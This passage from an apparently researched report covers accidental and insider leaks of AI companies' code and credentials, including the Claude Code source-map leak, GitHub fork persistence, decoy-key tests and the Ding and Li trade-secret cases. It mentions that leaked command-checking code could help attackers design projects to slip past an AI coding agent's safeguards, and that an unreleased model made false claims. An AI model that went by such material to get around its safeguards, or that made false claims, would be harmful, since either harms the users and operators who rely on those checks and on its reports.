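The bigger problem is that credentials often leak together, so the leaks are not independent. Meli and colleagues studied credentials that work only in combination with a second one. In their search data, at least 80% of the files that leaked one credential of such a pair also leaked the other within five lines. GitGuardian's original figures for 2024, which Kenney and colleagues quote, also suggest clustering. It found 23.8 million credentials that year, and 4.61% of the 69.6 million repositories it scanned contained at least one.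 If both figures cover the same repositories, those with leaks had about seven credentials each on average.

Suppose that one developer in ten puts a credential in 15% of commits and the other nine never do. The average is still 1.5%. If a single developer makes all 100 commits, the chance of a leak is now about 10%, the chance that this developer is the careless one. If 20 developers make five commits each, the chance is 68%. So the risk depends on how many people publish code and their habits, as well as the number of commits.

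The Claude Code figure is also out of date. GitGuardian counted 31 leaked credentials per 1,000 commits made with the tool in August 2025, the peak month, and 13 per 1,000 by December, about the same as for commits by people alone. The annual rate of 3.2% is slightly above the peak month's, so the two series must measure slightly different things. For much of the year, commits made with Claude Code were also about twice as long as others, so the rate per line of code was not very different. GitGuardian warns against blaming the tool, since a developer still decides what to publish. At December's rate, the formula gives a 73% chance of at least one leak in 100 commits, with or without Claude Code.

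### Why deleted material stays readable

Meli and colleagues repeatedly checked leaked credentials and found that 81% were still in place 16 days after discovery. None of the owners who removed a credential but kept the repository also removed it from the repository's history, so the deleted credentials could still be recovered.

Forks make deletion even harder because GitHub stores a repository and all its forks together in one network. Users tend to think of a fork as a "completely separate, isolated copy", Dylan Ayrey, the head of the scanning company Truffle Security, told IT Brew (2024). *Anyone can Access Deleted and Private Repository Data on GitHub*, by Ayrey's colleague Leon, describes the consequences of this shared storage.

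If an engineer adds a private training script to a company's public repository by mistake, and a stranger has already forked that repository, deleting it does not remove the script. GitHub makes the fork the new root of the network and keeps every commit, so the script remains readable through the fork even though the stranger never copied it. Reading it requires the commit's identifier, but GitHub accepts a shortened identifier that a program can guess, and an outside archive of GitHub activity has recorded the full identifiers for years.

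In another of Leon's cases, proprietary code leaks without anyone uploading it by mistake. A company develops a tool in a private repository and makes a private fork for features it wants to keep private. When it later makes the original repository public, everything its engineers committed to the fork before then becomes readable through the public repository. Leon describes this workflow as one of the most common ways to release open-source software.

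Leon reported these behaviours to GitHub, which replied that they were intended, and its documentation does describe them. He and his colleagues easily found 40 working keys in deleted forks of three widely forked repositories belonging to one large AI company. The security firm Neodyme found that commits can also stay reachable after a forced push, which overwrites a repository's history.

It is less clear how often forks matter in practice. In Meli and colleagues' data, only 0.11% of leaking repositories had forks, compared with 47.5% of a control group. Most leaks seem to happen in obscure repositories that nobody has forked. But thousands of people may fork a leading AI company's public repositories.

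### How fast outsiders use what they find

Several researchers have leaked working Amazon cloud keys on purpose and recorded who used them. The most informative test for private code is Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026). Codatus, a start-up that plans to sell alerts for repositories that become public, put a key in each of 75 private repositories and made them public for periods ranging from 60 seconds to 12 hours. The earliest use came after six minutes, and most first uses came at around eight minutes. Outsiders used the keys 139 times, including 38 times after Codatus had made the repository private again.

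Very little of this activity was an attack. One operation made 126 of the 139 uses, only to check repeatedly that the keys still worked. Another eight came from a machine running the scanner TruffleHog, and the remaining five came from a single machine that began listing what was in the account. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors internet threats, also planted keys. Outsiders tested them within minutes, but almost all the tests came from one company.

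Entro's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes another test, in which a security firm left keys on GitHub, on the text-sharing site Pastebin and on Reddit. According to Entro, the first attempts to use them came after 17 minutes on average, and after nine at the fastest. In ramimac.me's *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys*, however, a key left on GitLab, a smaller rival of GitHub, attracted no attackers. One likely reason is that GitHub publishes a live activity feed that anyone can watch, while GitLab has nothing as convenient.

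Automatic defences can act faster than outsiders or much more slowly. In the GitLab test, Amazon restricted the key 22 seconds after it appeared. In the Codatus test, GitHub's scanner reported the keys to Amazon, but the restrictions did not take effect until 4.5 to 9 hours after exposure. GitGuardian's free warning service sent Codatus email warnings for nine of the 75 repositories, though some of the others were public for only a minute.

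These decoy keys reveal only the visitors who try them, so they can't confirm Codatus's claim that a newly public repository stays undiscovered for six minutes. Meli and colleagues found that new files appeared in GitHub's search results after a median of 20 seconds, so copying could begin much sooner.

### The gap between detection and repair

Leaked credentials often keep working long after they are found. In January 2026 GitGuardian retested credentials that it had found in public code in 2022 and confirmed as working at the time. It reported that more than 64% still worked. For credentials from 2025, it put the share at 77%. These figures exclude credentials that their owners cancelled before GitGuardian's first check, so the share among all leaked credentials is lower. Some of the credentials that still work give access to nothing of value, but many probably remain in place because replacing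 a credential can break every system that relies on it.

Many warnings about leaked credentials get no response. GitGuardian sent 2.5 million automatic emails in 2025 to people who had published credentials. In a separate project with Google, it sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organisations whose private keys for website certificates had leaked, and fewer than 10% responded. The certificates stopped working only after the researchers contacted the authorities that had issued them. Wiz warned much more sophisticated companies, but almost half of its warnings either never reached the company or got no response. Many of the companies had no official channel for such reports. LangChain and ElevenLabs fixed their leaks promptly.

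A warning about leaked credentials can reach the wrong person, as happened in a US government case. KrebsOnSecurity's *Lessons Learned from CISA’s Recent GitHub Leak* (2026) reports that a contractor for CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, left dozens of the agency's credentials in a public repository for almost six months. The repository was named "Private-CISA" and included instructions for turning off GitHub's credential scanning. GitGuardian's system had emailed the contractor nine times, according to a summary on daily.dev. When GitGuardian's staff noticed the repository in May 2026 and reached the agency itself, partly through personal contacts, the repository was offline within 26 hours.

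In an independent study, *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) scanned about ten million websites and confirmed 1,748 working credentials for 14 services. The credentials had been public for 12 months on average. After the researchers contacted the owners, about half of the credentials disappeared within two weeks. That is a better result than GitGuardian's, perhaps because the researchers wrote to each organisation's security and administrative addresses and sent a reminder.

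In nearly all these cases, an outsider was warning an owner who wasn't monitoring public repositories. A company that does its own monitoring avoids the problem of emailed warnings going unanswered, if someone there has the authority to act on an alert.

### Code that leaks without a credential

None of these studies measures how often companies' proprietary code appears in public. The closest evidence is in part of GitGuardian's report, for which the company searched the internet for self-hosted GitLab servers and package registries. It found thousands that anyone could open without a password. GitGuardian judged the exposure unintentional, and some of the code carried confidentiality notices. Its scanner recognised a credential in only 12% of the GitLab repositories. Some of the rest may have been open-source projects that their owners were happy to share, but a credential scan would not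 have flagged any private code among them.

GitGuardian found at least one credential in 32.2% of internal repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones. It thinks developers are less careful when they believe nobody outside can see their work. So if a company accidentally makes a private repository public, there is perhaps a one-in-three chance that it contains a credential for a scanner to find. Otherwise, the company would need code matching or a canary string to notice the exposure. This estimate is rough because the internal repositories presumably belong to GitGuardian's customers and hold all kinds of software. Training code might contain credentials more often, since it has to connect to data stores and rented machines, or less often if a laboratory is strict about keeping them out.

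Code also leaks from places other than repositories. Of the credentials that Demir and colleagues found in websites' JavaScript, 62% were only in the compiled files that a site sends to its visitors, so scanning source code would usually have missed them. Released products can expose proprietary code in the same way.

GitGuardian and Wiz both gain customers when leaks look common, but the academic researchers, who had nothing to sell, also found many leaked credentials that stayed public for a long time. No similar study, commercial or academic, exists for proprietary code. To count those leaks, researchers would need companies to share their private repositories, or at least fingerprints of them, for comparison. A company that found its own code in public would also have little reason to announce it.

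## Accidental leaks at AI companies and their contractors

A few leaks at AI companies are documented well enough to trace from the original mistake to the surviving copies. The most fully documented is a leak at Anthropic in March 2026.

### The Claude Code leak

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming tool. It runs on a developer's computer, where it sends requests to Anthropic's models and lets them read files and run commands. The leak exposed the tool's source code, about 1,900 files containing 512,000 lines. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* that the leak did not expose the Claude model's weights, and published descriptions of the files mention no training code. The case is therefore good evidence of how code leaks and spreads, but only indirect evidence about the loss of training methods.

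Anthropic distributes Claude Code through the JavaScript package site npm. Before publishing, a company normally runs its source code through a program that merges the files, deletes the comments and shortens the names. Take this made-up function:

```typescript
// Ask again if the model returns nothing
function answerOrRetry(answer: string, request: Request) {
  return answer || sendAgain(request)
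}
```

The published version might be `function a(b,c){return b||d(c)}`, which does the same thing as the original code but leaves a reader to guess its purpose. To trace errors in this compressed code, engineers use a source map, a debugging file that links each piece of it to the original line. Anyone else who gets the source map can trace the code back in the same way.

Version 2.1.88 of Claude Code included a 59.8-megabyte source map. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, this file pointed to a zip archive of the full source on Anthropic's own cloud storage. On this account, Anthropic both released the map and left the archive open to anyone with the address. A password on the archive would have made releasing the map much less serious. *Inside Claude Code*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the finder decoded the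 source from the map itself. That is also possible, since a source map can contain the complete text of the original files, and 59.8 megabytes is enough for about 117 characters in each of the 512,000 lines.

The mistake was easy to make because Bun, the software on which Claude Code runs, creates source maps unless somebody switches them off, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File*. A developer can tell npm to exclude all source maps or to include only the files on a list. The list is safer because it keeps out new kinds of files by default. A trial run also shows what a package contains before it is published. Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer, said that the release process had a few manual steps and the team got one wrong. An outside security researcher told Nolan that someone seemed to have taken a shortcut around the normal safeguards,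 which Anthropic denied.

Venable thinks security reviews often miss this kind of mistake because they look for flaws that an attacker could exploit. The released program worked as it should, and the mistake was releasing an extra file with it. Venable recommends a separate check before each release for source maps, debugging data, internal addresses and links to storage.

VentureBeat's *Claude Code's source code appears to have leaked* (2026) reports that Chaofan Shou, an intern at the blockchain start-up Solayer Labs, announced the leak on X with a download link at 4:23 a.m. US Eastern time on March 31. VentureBeat reports that the package went live earlier that morning, while *Inside Claude Code* dates it to March 30, perhaps because it was still the previous evening in California. Either way, the package had probably been public for only a few hours when Shou posted. It is not publicly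 known whether anyone at Anthropic had noticed by then.

People had been copying the code to GitHub for hours before Anthropic withdrew the package. The company later released version 2.1.89. It called the leak a packaging error, not a security breach, and said that no sensitive customer data or credentials were involved. If so, a credential scanner would have found nothing in the package.

Confidentiality agreements were almost irrelevant here because the staff who prepared the release did not know they were disclosing anything, and Shou and the people who copied the code had no relationship with Anthropic.

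### What competitors could learn from it

Some of what leaked was design knowledge that can be stated in a few sentences, such as how Claude Code keeps information between tasks. According to VentureBeat, the model's context always includes a short index, in which each line gives the location of stored information. The model opens those files only when it needs them, and searches old transcripts for particular words instead of rereading them in full. It updates the index only after successfully writing a file, and is instructed to check remembered facts against the actual code before relying on them. A competitor's engineer who reads this description can build something similar even if a takedown notice gets the leaked code removed.

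The product's source code also contained results from model development, the kind that companies keep in experiment logs. Engineers had noted that the eighth version of an unreleased model, code-named Capybara, made false claims 29 to 30% of the time, compared with 16.7% for the fourth version. Other files showed features that Anthropic had built but not released, including an assistant called Kairos that works in the background while the user is idle.

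Observers disagree about how much of this was new. One commenter quoted by InfoQ argued that anyone who wanted the code already had it, because every copy of Claude Code includes the compressed program, with its instructions to the models in plain text. Outside developers had already reverse-engineered the tool. InfoQ replies that the original names, comments and file structure made the leak qualitatively different, and the details of the leak support this.

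Compression deletes comments, so the ordinary package would not have included notes such as the ones on Capybara's false claims. It probably lacked the unreleased features too, since Anthropic had switched them off in the published version.

The leak may also have made Claude Code's users less safe. The leaked code includes more than 2,500 lines that check commands before the tool runs them. VentureBeat warned that attackers could study these checks and design malicious projects to get past them. It also predicted that competitors could build similar agents for a fraction of the research budget, but nobody has measured what any competitor gained.

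### The takedown notices

Anthropic used copyright law to have the copies removed from GitHub. The sender of a takedown notice swears under penalty of perjury that they own the copyright or act for the owner, and GitHub does not hold a hearing before removing the material.

In *A Better DMCA Process* (2014), GitHub promised that it would no longer disable forks along with the original repository unless the takedown notice explicitly included them. But if a network of forks has more than 100 repositories, and the sender claims that all or most of the forks infringe as much as the original, GitHub may disable the entire network. Anthropic's notice met both conditions, as PiunikaWeb (2026) reported, and GitHub disabled more than 8,100 repositories.

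Many of the repositories targeted by the takedown notices contained no leaked code. Anthropic also keeps a public Claude Code repository with documentation and examples, which developers are free to fork. Some developers who had forked it received notices, including one who had only edited a skill. This probably happened because the leaked copy was in the same network as their forks, so a claim about "most" of the network also covered them. Cherny said that this was unintentional and that Anthropic was working with GitHub to fix it.

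Jenkins (2026) writes in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* that Anthropic narrowed its takedown request within hours to one repository and 96 forks, or 1.2% of the number of repositories first disabled. The 8,100 in the title probably counts repositories rather than notices, because a single notice can cover thousands of repositories. By Jenkins' figures, 2,661 notices affected 47,288 repositories in 2025, an average of about 18 per notice.

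The narrowing makes it hard to say how many copies there were. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedown Requests To Remove 8,000+ Copies of Claude Code* (2026), reported that more than 8,000 copies and adaptations were removed, which is too high if many of the repositories did not contain the leaked code. *Inside Claude Code* puts the number of forks before removal at more than 40,000 but does not explain how it reached that figure, which may include forks of other copies. These figures do not include files that people saved on their own computers.

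By April 1 the direct copies were harder to find on GitHub, so the notices had some effect. They may also help Anthropic in a later lawsuit by showing that it objected at once. But the first sweep lost the company some goodwill among the developers who use its product. Venable cites the episode as a reason to send narrow notices, since broad ones disrupt legitimate projects and prompt formal objections.

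### The rewritten version

While Anthropic was still trying to get direct copies removed, a Korean developer, Sigrid Jin, used OpenAI's programming agent Codex to rewrite the core of Claude Code in another language, Python. Jin published the result as Claw Code within a day of the leak. It soon had 100,000 bookmarks, and Jenkins calls it the fastest-growing repository in GitHub's history. According to Slashdot's summary of the Journal's report, a programmer, apparently Jin, wrote on GitHub that the aim was to keep the information available without risking a takedown.

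Companies have long used clean-room design to reproduce a competitor's software lawfully. One team studies the original and describes what it does, and a second team, which has never seen the original, writes a new program from that description. An AI system can do both teams' work in an evening. One Slashdot commenter described a Rust version in which one agent read the leaked code and wrote a specification, and another agent programmed from it. It is unclear whether two sessions of an AI model count as separate teams, and Jenkins notes that courts have yet to apply the idea of independent creation to AI.

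Claw Code's maintainers say that independent audits found no proprietary Anthropic code in it. Jenkins considers this claim legally untested without a direct comparison with the original. Even a comparison might not settle the question, because many of the AI rewrites that Moumoula and colleagues tested had little textual similarity to their originals. Anthropic would also face difficulty in court because about 90% of Claude Code was reportedly written with Claude Code, and it is uncertain how much copyright a company has in such material.

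Jenkins found Claw Code still online at the end of April, and a Rust version, UltraWorkers' *Claw Code*, was public in July. The Rust version accepts a key for OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. The takedown notices thus removed many copies of the text but left its functions available to anyone, including users of a competitor's models.

### Anthropic's earlier leaks

In February 2025, according to Nolan, an early version of Claude Code exposed its original code and how the tool connected to Anthropic's internal systems. InfoQ attributes the leak to the same mistake with source maps as in 2026. Anthropic withdrew the software and had public copies of the code removed.

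GitHub's public log still contains the takedown notices from March 2025. In the larger case, Anthropic named a repository and fewer than 200 forks, and claimed that all or most of the forks infringed (GitHub, 2025). Under its rule for such claims, GitHub disabled the whole network of 438 repositories. The same rule led it to disable thousands of unrelated forks a year later. Anthropic had reason to know by then that such a claim could disable repositories it had not named.

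The second notice concerned OpenAGI, a project its developer openly described as built from code extracted from the official Claude Code package, with the login requirement removed. Anthropic named this repository and 11 forks, but people kept forking it while GitHub handled the request, and GitHub (2025) disabled 15 repositories in the end.

A different mistake exposed Anthropic's plans a few days before the 2026 leak. The company had left close to 3,000 files publicly accessible, including a draft announcement of a powerful new model, Mythos. Journalists at Fortune found the draft and published its main points. Removing the files afterwards could not make the model's existence secret again, although Anthropic announced Mythos itself only weeks later, in April.

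### Two exposed keys at xAI

A member of the technical staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, left an access key in a public GitHub repository. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), the key gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained models, including unreleased versions of the chatbot Grok. Some appeared to have been trained on data from Musk's other companies, SpaceX and Tesla. Anyone with the key could query the models, but there is no report that it allowed anyone to download their weights.

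GitGuardian's scanner found the key and sent the employee an automatic warning on March 2, 2025. Almost two months later, Philippe Caturegli of the security consultancy Seralys publicised the leak on LinkedIn, and GitGuardian's staff looked into it. The key still worked when they contacted xAI's security team on April 30. The team told them to report the problem through its reward programme for security flaws, and a few hours later the repository was gone.

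The key was usable for at least 59 days. It may have worked for longer, because deleting a repository does not cancel a key, and KrebsOnSecurity does not say when xAI cancelled this one. It is also unknown whether anyone misused the key, but somebody probably at least tried it, since decoy keys on GitHub have been tried within minutes.

As in the CISA case, the automatic warning went only to the person who had made the mistake. If xAI had scanned its employees' public repositories itself, the key might have stayed active for only a day.

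In July 2025, a staff member of the US Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models (AI Frontiers, *The Hidden AI Frontier*, 2025). As in the earlier leak, the key was in a public GitHub repository. Press reports at the time said that GitGuardian had warned the staff member, who took the repository down, but that the key still worked afterwards. A search limited to xAI employees' accounts would have missed this leak.

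AI Frontiers also mentions an exposure at the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. Researchers at Wiz found a DeepSeek database containing chat histories and credentials open on the internet without a password, and DeepSeek closed it after they contacted the company. Scanning code repositories would not have found the database.

### LLaMA, an early leak of model weights

The best-known leak of model weights happened in 2023. That February, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan.

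Someone deliberately breached the terms, so this was not an accident at Meta, but it tested how well an agreement protects files once many people hold them. The link led to a torrent, a form of file sharing in which everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it to others, so no single host could remove it. The largest model had 65 billion weights, which fill 130 gigabytes at two bytes each. Sending that much data over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about 17 minutes, while a leading model today would take hours.

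Meta did not need monitoring to learn of the leak, because the link soon circulated openly, even in a proposed change to Meta's GitHub repository. Meta sent takedown notices to sites that hosted the weights or helped people download them, but the torrent remained. No one has publicly identified the person responsible, so Meta had no obvious person to sue for breach of contract. In July 2023, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download and allowed commercial use under most conditions.

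### Contractors: Scale AI and Mercor

AI companies also give confidential material to outside firms that supply training data. These firms hire large numbers of people to write sample answers, grade a model's responses or test it for weaknesses. The instructions for this work can show what a client is trying to improve. Leaks of this material come closer to exposing training methods than the Claude Code leak did.

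In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale AI, one of the largest of these firms, had left thousands of pages of project documents open to anyone who had the link. The documents covered work for Google, Meta and xAI, and some were marked "confidential". They included instructions for improving Google's chatbot and prompts for training xAI's. Other files listed contractors' names and private email addresses. The mistake was a sharing setting in Google Docs, which Scale used to give a large and changing workforce easy access to instructions.

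Reporters found the documents, and Scale said it had disabled public sharing from its systems and would investigate. It is not publicly known who else had opened or saved them. A client searching GitHub for its own code would not have found the documents, because they did not contain code and were not on GitHub. A client could have discovered the problem by asking a few of Scale's workers how they received their instructions, or by auditing Scale, if its contract allowed that.

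The incident at Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to produce training data, was a break-in. Attackers had inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, a free software package that many companies use to connect their programs to AI models. The code stole credentials from computers on which the package was installed. Mercor confirmed at the end of March 2026 that it was among the thousands of companies affected. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken a large amount of Mercor's data, including source code.

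It is much less certain what the thieves obtained from Mercor's clients. Wired reported in April that Meta had paused its work with Mercor and that OpenAI was investigating whether its training data had been exposed. Those reactions show that the clients took the risk seriously, but not that any particular dataset or instruction leaked.

The contracts between these firms and their clients are not public, so this section can only describe what the usual terms could do. A duty to report incidents promptly would let a client start investigating before the press reports the leak. A client could also suspend the work, as Meta did, or claim damages, though suppliers commonly negotiate a limit on their liability.

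The clause in a confidentiality agreement most likely to reduce the harm from a leak is the duty to return or destroy material. If a contractor deletes each project's files when the project ends, a later mistake or break-in exposes only current work. This duty is of little use unless the client checks that the files have been deleted, and in a workforce of thousands, people may well have kept their own copies.

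### Leaks that never become news

Case reports are a poor guide to how often accidental leaks happen. Even the number of source-map leaks at Anthropic, a company that journalists watch closely, is uncertain. Axios called the March 2026 leak the second in just over a year, while InfoQ wrote that it was reportedly the third error of its kind. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many packages the company had released without a mistake.

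News reports make monitoring look less effective than it is, because the leaks they cover are mostly those in which something also went wrong afterwards. If the xAI employee had cancelled the key on the day of GitGuardian's first email, Caturegli would have had nothing to publicise. Similarly, there is no story to report when a company finds its own training script on an engineer's personal account and deletes it within the hour.

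The record also omits leaks that nobody noticed or reported, which biases it in the other direction. Thousands of curious users look inside each new version of a popular tool like Claude Code, but a training script in an obscure repository gets no such scrutiny, and a competitor who found it would have good reason to keep quiet.

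## Copying by insiders as shown in court records

Deliberate copying by insiders rarely becomes public unless it leads to a court case. The most detailed accounts are in court files, where a company or prosecutor has to give dates, describe the copied files and explain how the copying was discovered. Federal prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing documents about AI supercomputing. xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li. Apple sued OpenAI, and Apple and OpenAI each now accuse departing staff of keeping company files. A jury has weighed the evidence only in Ding's case, so the other claims are allegations.

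### Ding's agreement and Google's monitoring

Ding signed Google's employment agreement on February 20, 2019, almost three months before he started work. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he promised to hold confidential information "in strict confidence", to use it only for Google's benefit and to keep no copies after leaving. He also agreed not to take other work directly related to Google's business. The day after he started, he signed a code of conduct that repeated the duty to protect trade secrets.

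Google also logged what employees did on its network, including transfers to file-sharing services, and ran data loss prevention software, which monitors transfers into and out of a network. It compared where employees scanned their badges with where their accounts logged in, and limited network access for staff who travelled to China, Iran or North Korea. Only people whose jobs required it could open the documents that Ding later took. Ding had access because he wrote software that helped graphics chips run efficiently in Google's data centres.

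The prosecutors listed these precautions because they had to show that Google had taken reasonable measures to protect its trade secrets. They needed the precautions to look thorough and had no reason to dwell on the gaps.

### How Google found the copies

From May 21, 2022 to May 2, 2023, Ding uploaded documents on and off to a personal account on Google's own cloud service. He changed the form of the documents before uploading them, which according to the indictment helped him avoid immediate detection.

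Less than a month after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, offered Ding a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. Ding spent almost five months in China from October 2022 and joined meetings to raise money for Rongshu. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, which proposed to build software for running AI training across large numbers of chips. He did not tell Google about either company.

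Google's monitoring caught Ding once, after he uploaded more files to a second personal account on December 2, 2023, while he was in China. A Google investigator was questioning him by December 8. Ding said he wanted a record of his own work and did not intend to leave Google. He then signed an affidavit stating that he had searched all his devices and accounts and permanently deleted everything non-public from his job. This was false, because the files from his earlier uploads were still in the first account, where the FBI found them in January.

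Google apparently accepted the affidavit as true. Its logs already contained the earlier uploads, but according to the indictment nobody went through Ding's history until December 29. In those three weeks he booked a one-way flight to Beijing and, on December 26, resigned. Less than two weeks before resigning, he also downloaded the stolen documents to his own computer, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The download therefore came after he had sworn that he no longer had any such material.

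Ding was caught because he promoted Zhisuan publicly. The company had joined a Chinese start-up programme called MiraclePlus, and on November 24 he had pitched it to investors at a conference in Beijing. The Wire China reports that on December 29 Google's security staff received a tip about his activities there. They cut off his network access, locked his laptop, searched his past activity and found the uploads. Video from the entrance to his building also showed a colleague scanning his badge on days when Ding was in China.

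Google therefore took 587 days, about 19 months, to discover the first upload and 241 days to discover the last of that series. A full search of his history on December 8 would have revealed the uploads only three weeks sooner, but that would have been before he resigned and before he moved the documents onto his own machine.

### How much Ding took

Published figures for what Ding took range from 500 files to 14,000 pages, mostly because they count different things. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) described more than 500 files and charged him with four counts of theft. Prosecutors replaced it eleven months later with one that described more than 1,000 files and sorted the trade secrets into seven categories. Both indictments refer to the same account and dates, so investigators had presumably worked through more of the material by then. The government eventually counted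 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

After the verdict, the Department of Justice said that "more than two thousand pages" contained trade secrets. These are probably a subset of the 14,000, in which case about one page in seven of what he took supported the charges. A company can call almost any internal document confidential, but prosecutors have to prove that a document contains a trade secret before they can rely on it, so they had good reason to pick the strongest ones. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) puts the number of Google documents before the jury at over 100. If those documents made up the 2,000 pages, they averaged about 20 pages each, compared with 11 for the whole collection, which is plausible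 for technical specifications.

The documents described Google's AI chips, its systems of graphics chips, the network cards that connect them and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer. A competitor could use this information to build a better data centre for training models. The documents would not have shown Ding how to train any particular model, so they were not training code, but they were more closely related to it than the material in the Claude Code leak was.

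### The verdict, the partial acquittal and the sentence

The jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts in January 2026, after an 11-day trial in San Francisco. Prosecutors had charged him with one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each of the seven categories of trade secrets. To prove espionage, they also had to show that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. The Department of Justice called this the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

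Judge Vince Chhabria had doubts about that half of the verdict because of the dates. The prosecutors had told the jury that the theft consisted of the uploads, which ended in spring 2023. But most of their evidence about the Chinese state was from that autumn and winter, when Ding circulated slides that cited national AI policy and applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai. The prosecutors replied that a jury could reasonably infer a plan going back to May 2022, and that the download in December 2023 was part of the same crime. Chhabria answered that they had never presented the download to the jury as a theft.

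On August 20, 2026, Chhabria acquitted Ding of the seven espionage counts. He wrote that the evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The seven theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

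On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. He was also fined $2,500 according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, but $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). One figure probably has an extra or missing zero. Either fine is far below the maximum of $250,000 for each theft count, as is the prison term below the maximum of ten years for each.

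It is hard to know how much this sentence would deter another engineer. The restitution is slightly more than a year's salary at the rate Rongshu offered, and Ding also has a criminal record. But his lawyers argued at trial that there was no evidence he meant to use any of the documents for his company or for China. A judge might be much harsher on someone who had built a working product from stolen designs.

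Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October 2026 the US government also sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) names them as Zhisuan, the management company behind MiraclePlus, and three related partnerships. The sanctions prohibit Americans from investing in them.

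### xAI's case against Xuechen Li

Li signed xAI's agreement on confidential information and inventions on February 26, 2024. In its complaint, xAI alleges that he accepted a job at OpenAI, copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal system on July 25, 2025, and resigned three days later. The company says it discovered the copying on August 11 while reviewing its security logs.

If those dates are right, Google took 19 months to discover the copying and xAI took 17 days. By then Li had been gone for two weeks. xAI could tell from the logs that files had left the laptop, but not what had happened to them since.

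xAI sued at the end of August. On September 2 Judge Rita Lin granted a temporary restraining order, a short-term measure that a court can take on preliminary evidence, long before any trial. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), she gave Li three business days to do the following:

- Surrender his personal devices and online accounts for up to 14 days, so that examiners could find and remove xAI's information.
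- Return any copies on paper.
- List in writing every place, device and account where he had ever kept or opened the information.
- Hand over his passwords, and help xAI to recover any he had forgotten.

These demands covered only devices and accounts that Li had created or used since joining xAI. He could buy new devices and open new accounts, as long as he moved nothing from the old ones. He also had to answer written questions under oath within a week and give testimony within ten days.

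Lin also prohibited Li from deleting anything. Google, by contrast, had asked Ding to destroy his copies himself and sign a statement that he had done so. Deleting files privately may also destroy evidence of where else they went.

Until xAI confirmed that all its information had been deleted, Li could not have any role in generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor, or discuss the subject with a competitor's employees, suppliers or customers.

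The order left open whether xAI would get into Li's accounts. Theft of trade secrets is a crime as well as a civil wrong, and the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from having to incriminate themselves. It gives little protection to files that already exist. But if Li unlocked an account, or wrote down where he had kept xAI's files, he might be admitting that he had them and knew it, and a prosecutor could use the admission. Lin gave him one day to name the demands he refused to meet on this ground. Both sides then had until September 8 to argue whether she should compel him anyway. Li's confidential exchanges with his lawyers were a separate obstacle, and she suggested that an outside examiner could copy the devices and black out the protected parts.

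The order limited Li's work until xAI confirmed the deletion, which xAI could hardly do without looking inside his accounts. Li therefore had to either open them, which might help a prosecutor, or stay out of generative AI while the order ran. In Lin's preliminary view, the limits on his work raised no Fifth Amendment problem. The order was due to expire on October 7, 2025 unless the court extended it.

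xAI also sued OpenAI separately, and Lin dismissed that suit in June 2026, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports. The dismissal was about OpenAI's liability. It did not decide whether Li had broken his own agreement, so xAI's allegations against him remain unproven.

The agreement helped xAI more in practice than Ding's had helped Google. Lin based her order on breaches of it and adopted its definition of confidential information, so the two sides did not first have to argue about what the order covered. xAI got the order 22 days after it found the alleged copying, which is fast for a court, but 39 days after the copying itself.

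### Apple and OpenAI accuse each other's recruits

Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI is mainly about consumer hardware, so it is only indirect evidence about machine-learning code. Apple filed it in July 2026 and also named OpenAI's hardware subsidiary io Products and two former Apple employees as defendants, alleging a coordinated scheme to take confidential information (Law360, *Apple Alleges OpenAI, Ex-Employees Took Trade Secrets*). Apple later alleged that at least 11 more former employees kept or used its information (Law360, *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*), and by December it was alleging the theft of 481 trade secrets (Dent, 2026, *Apple claims in court filing that OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets*).

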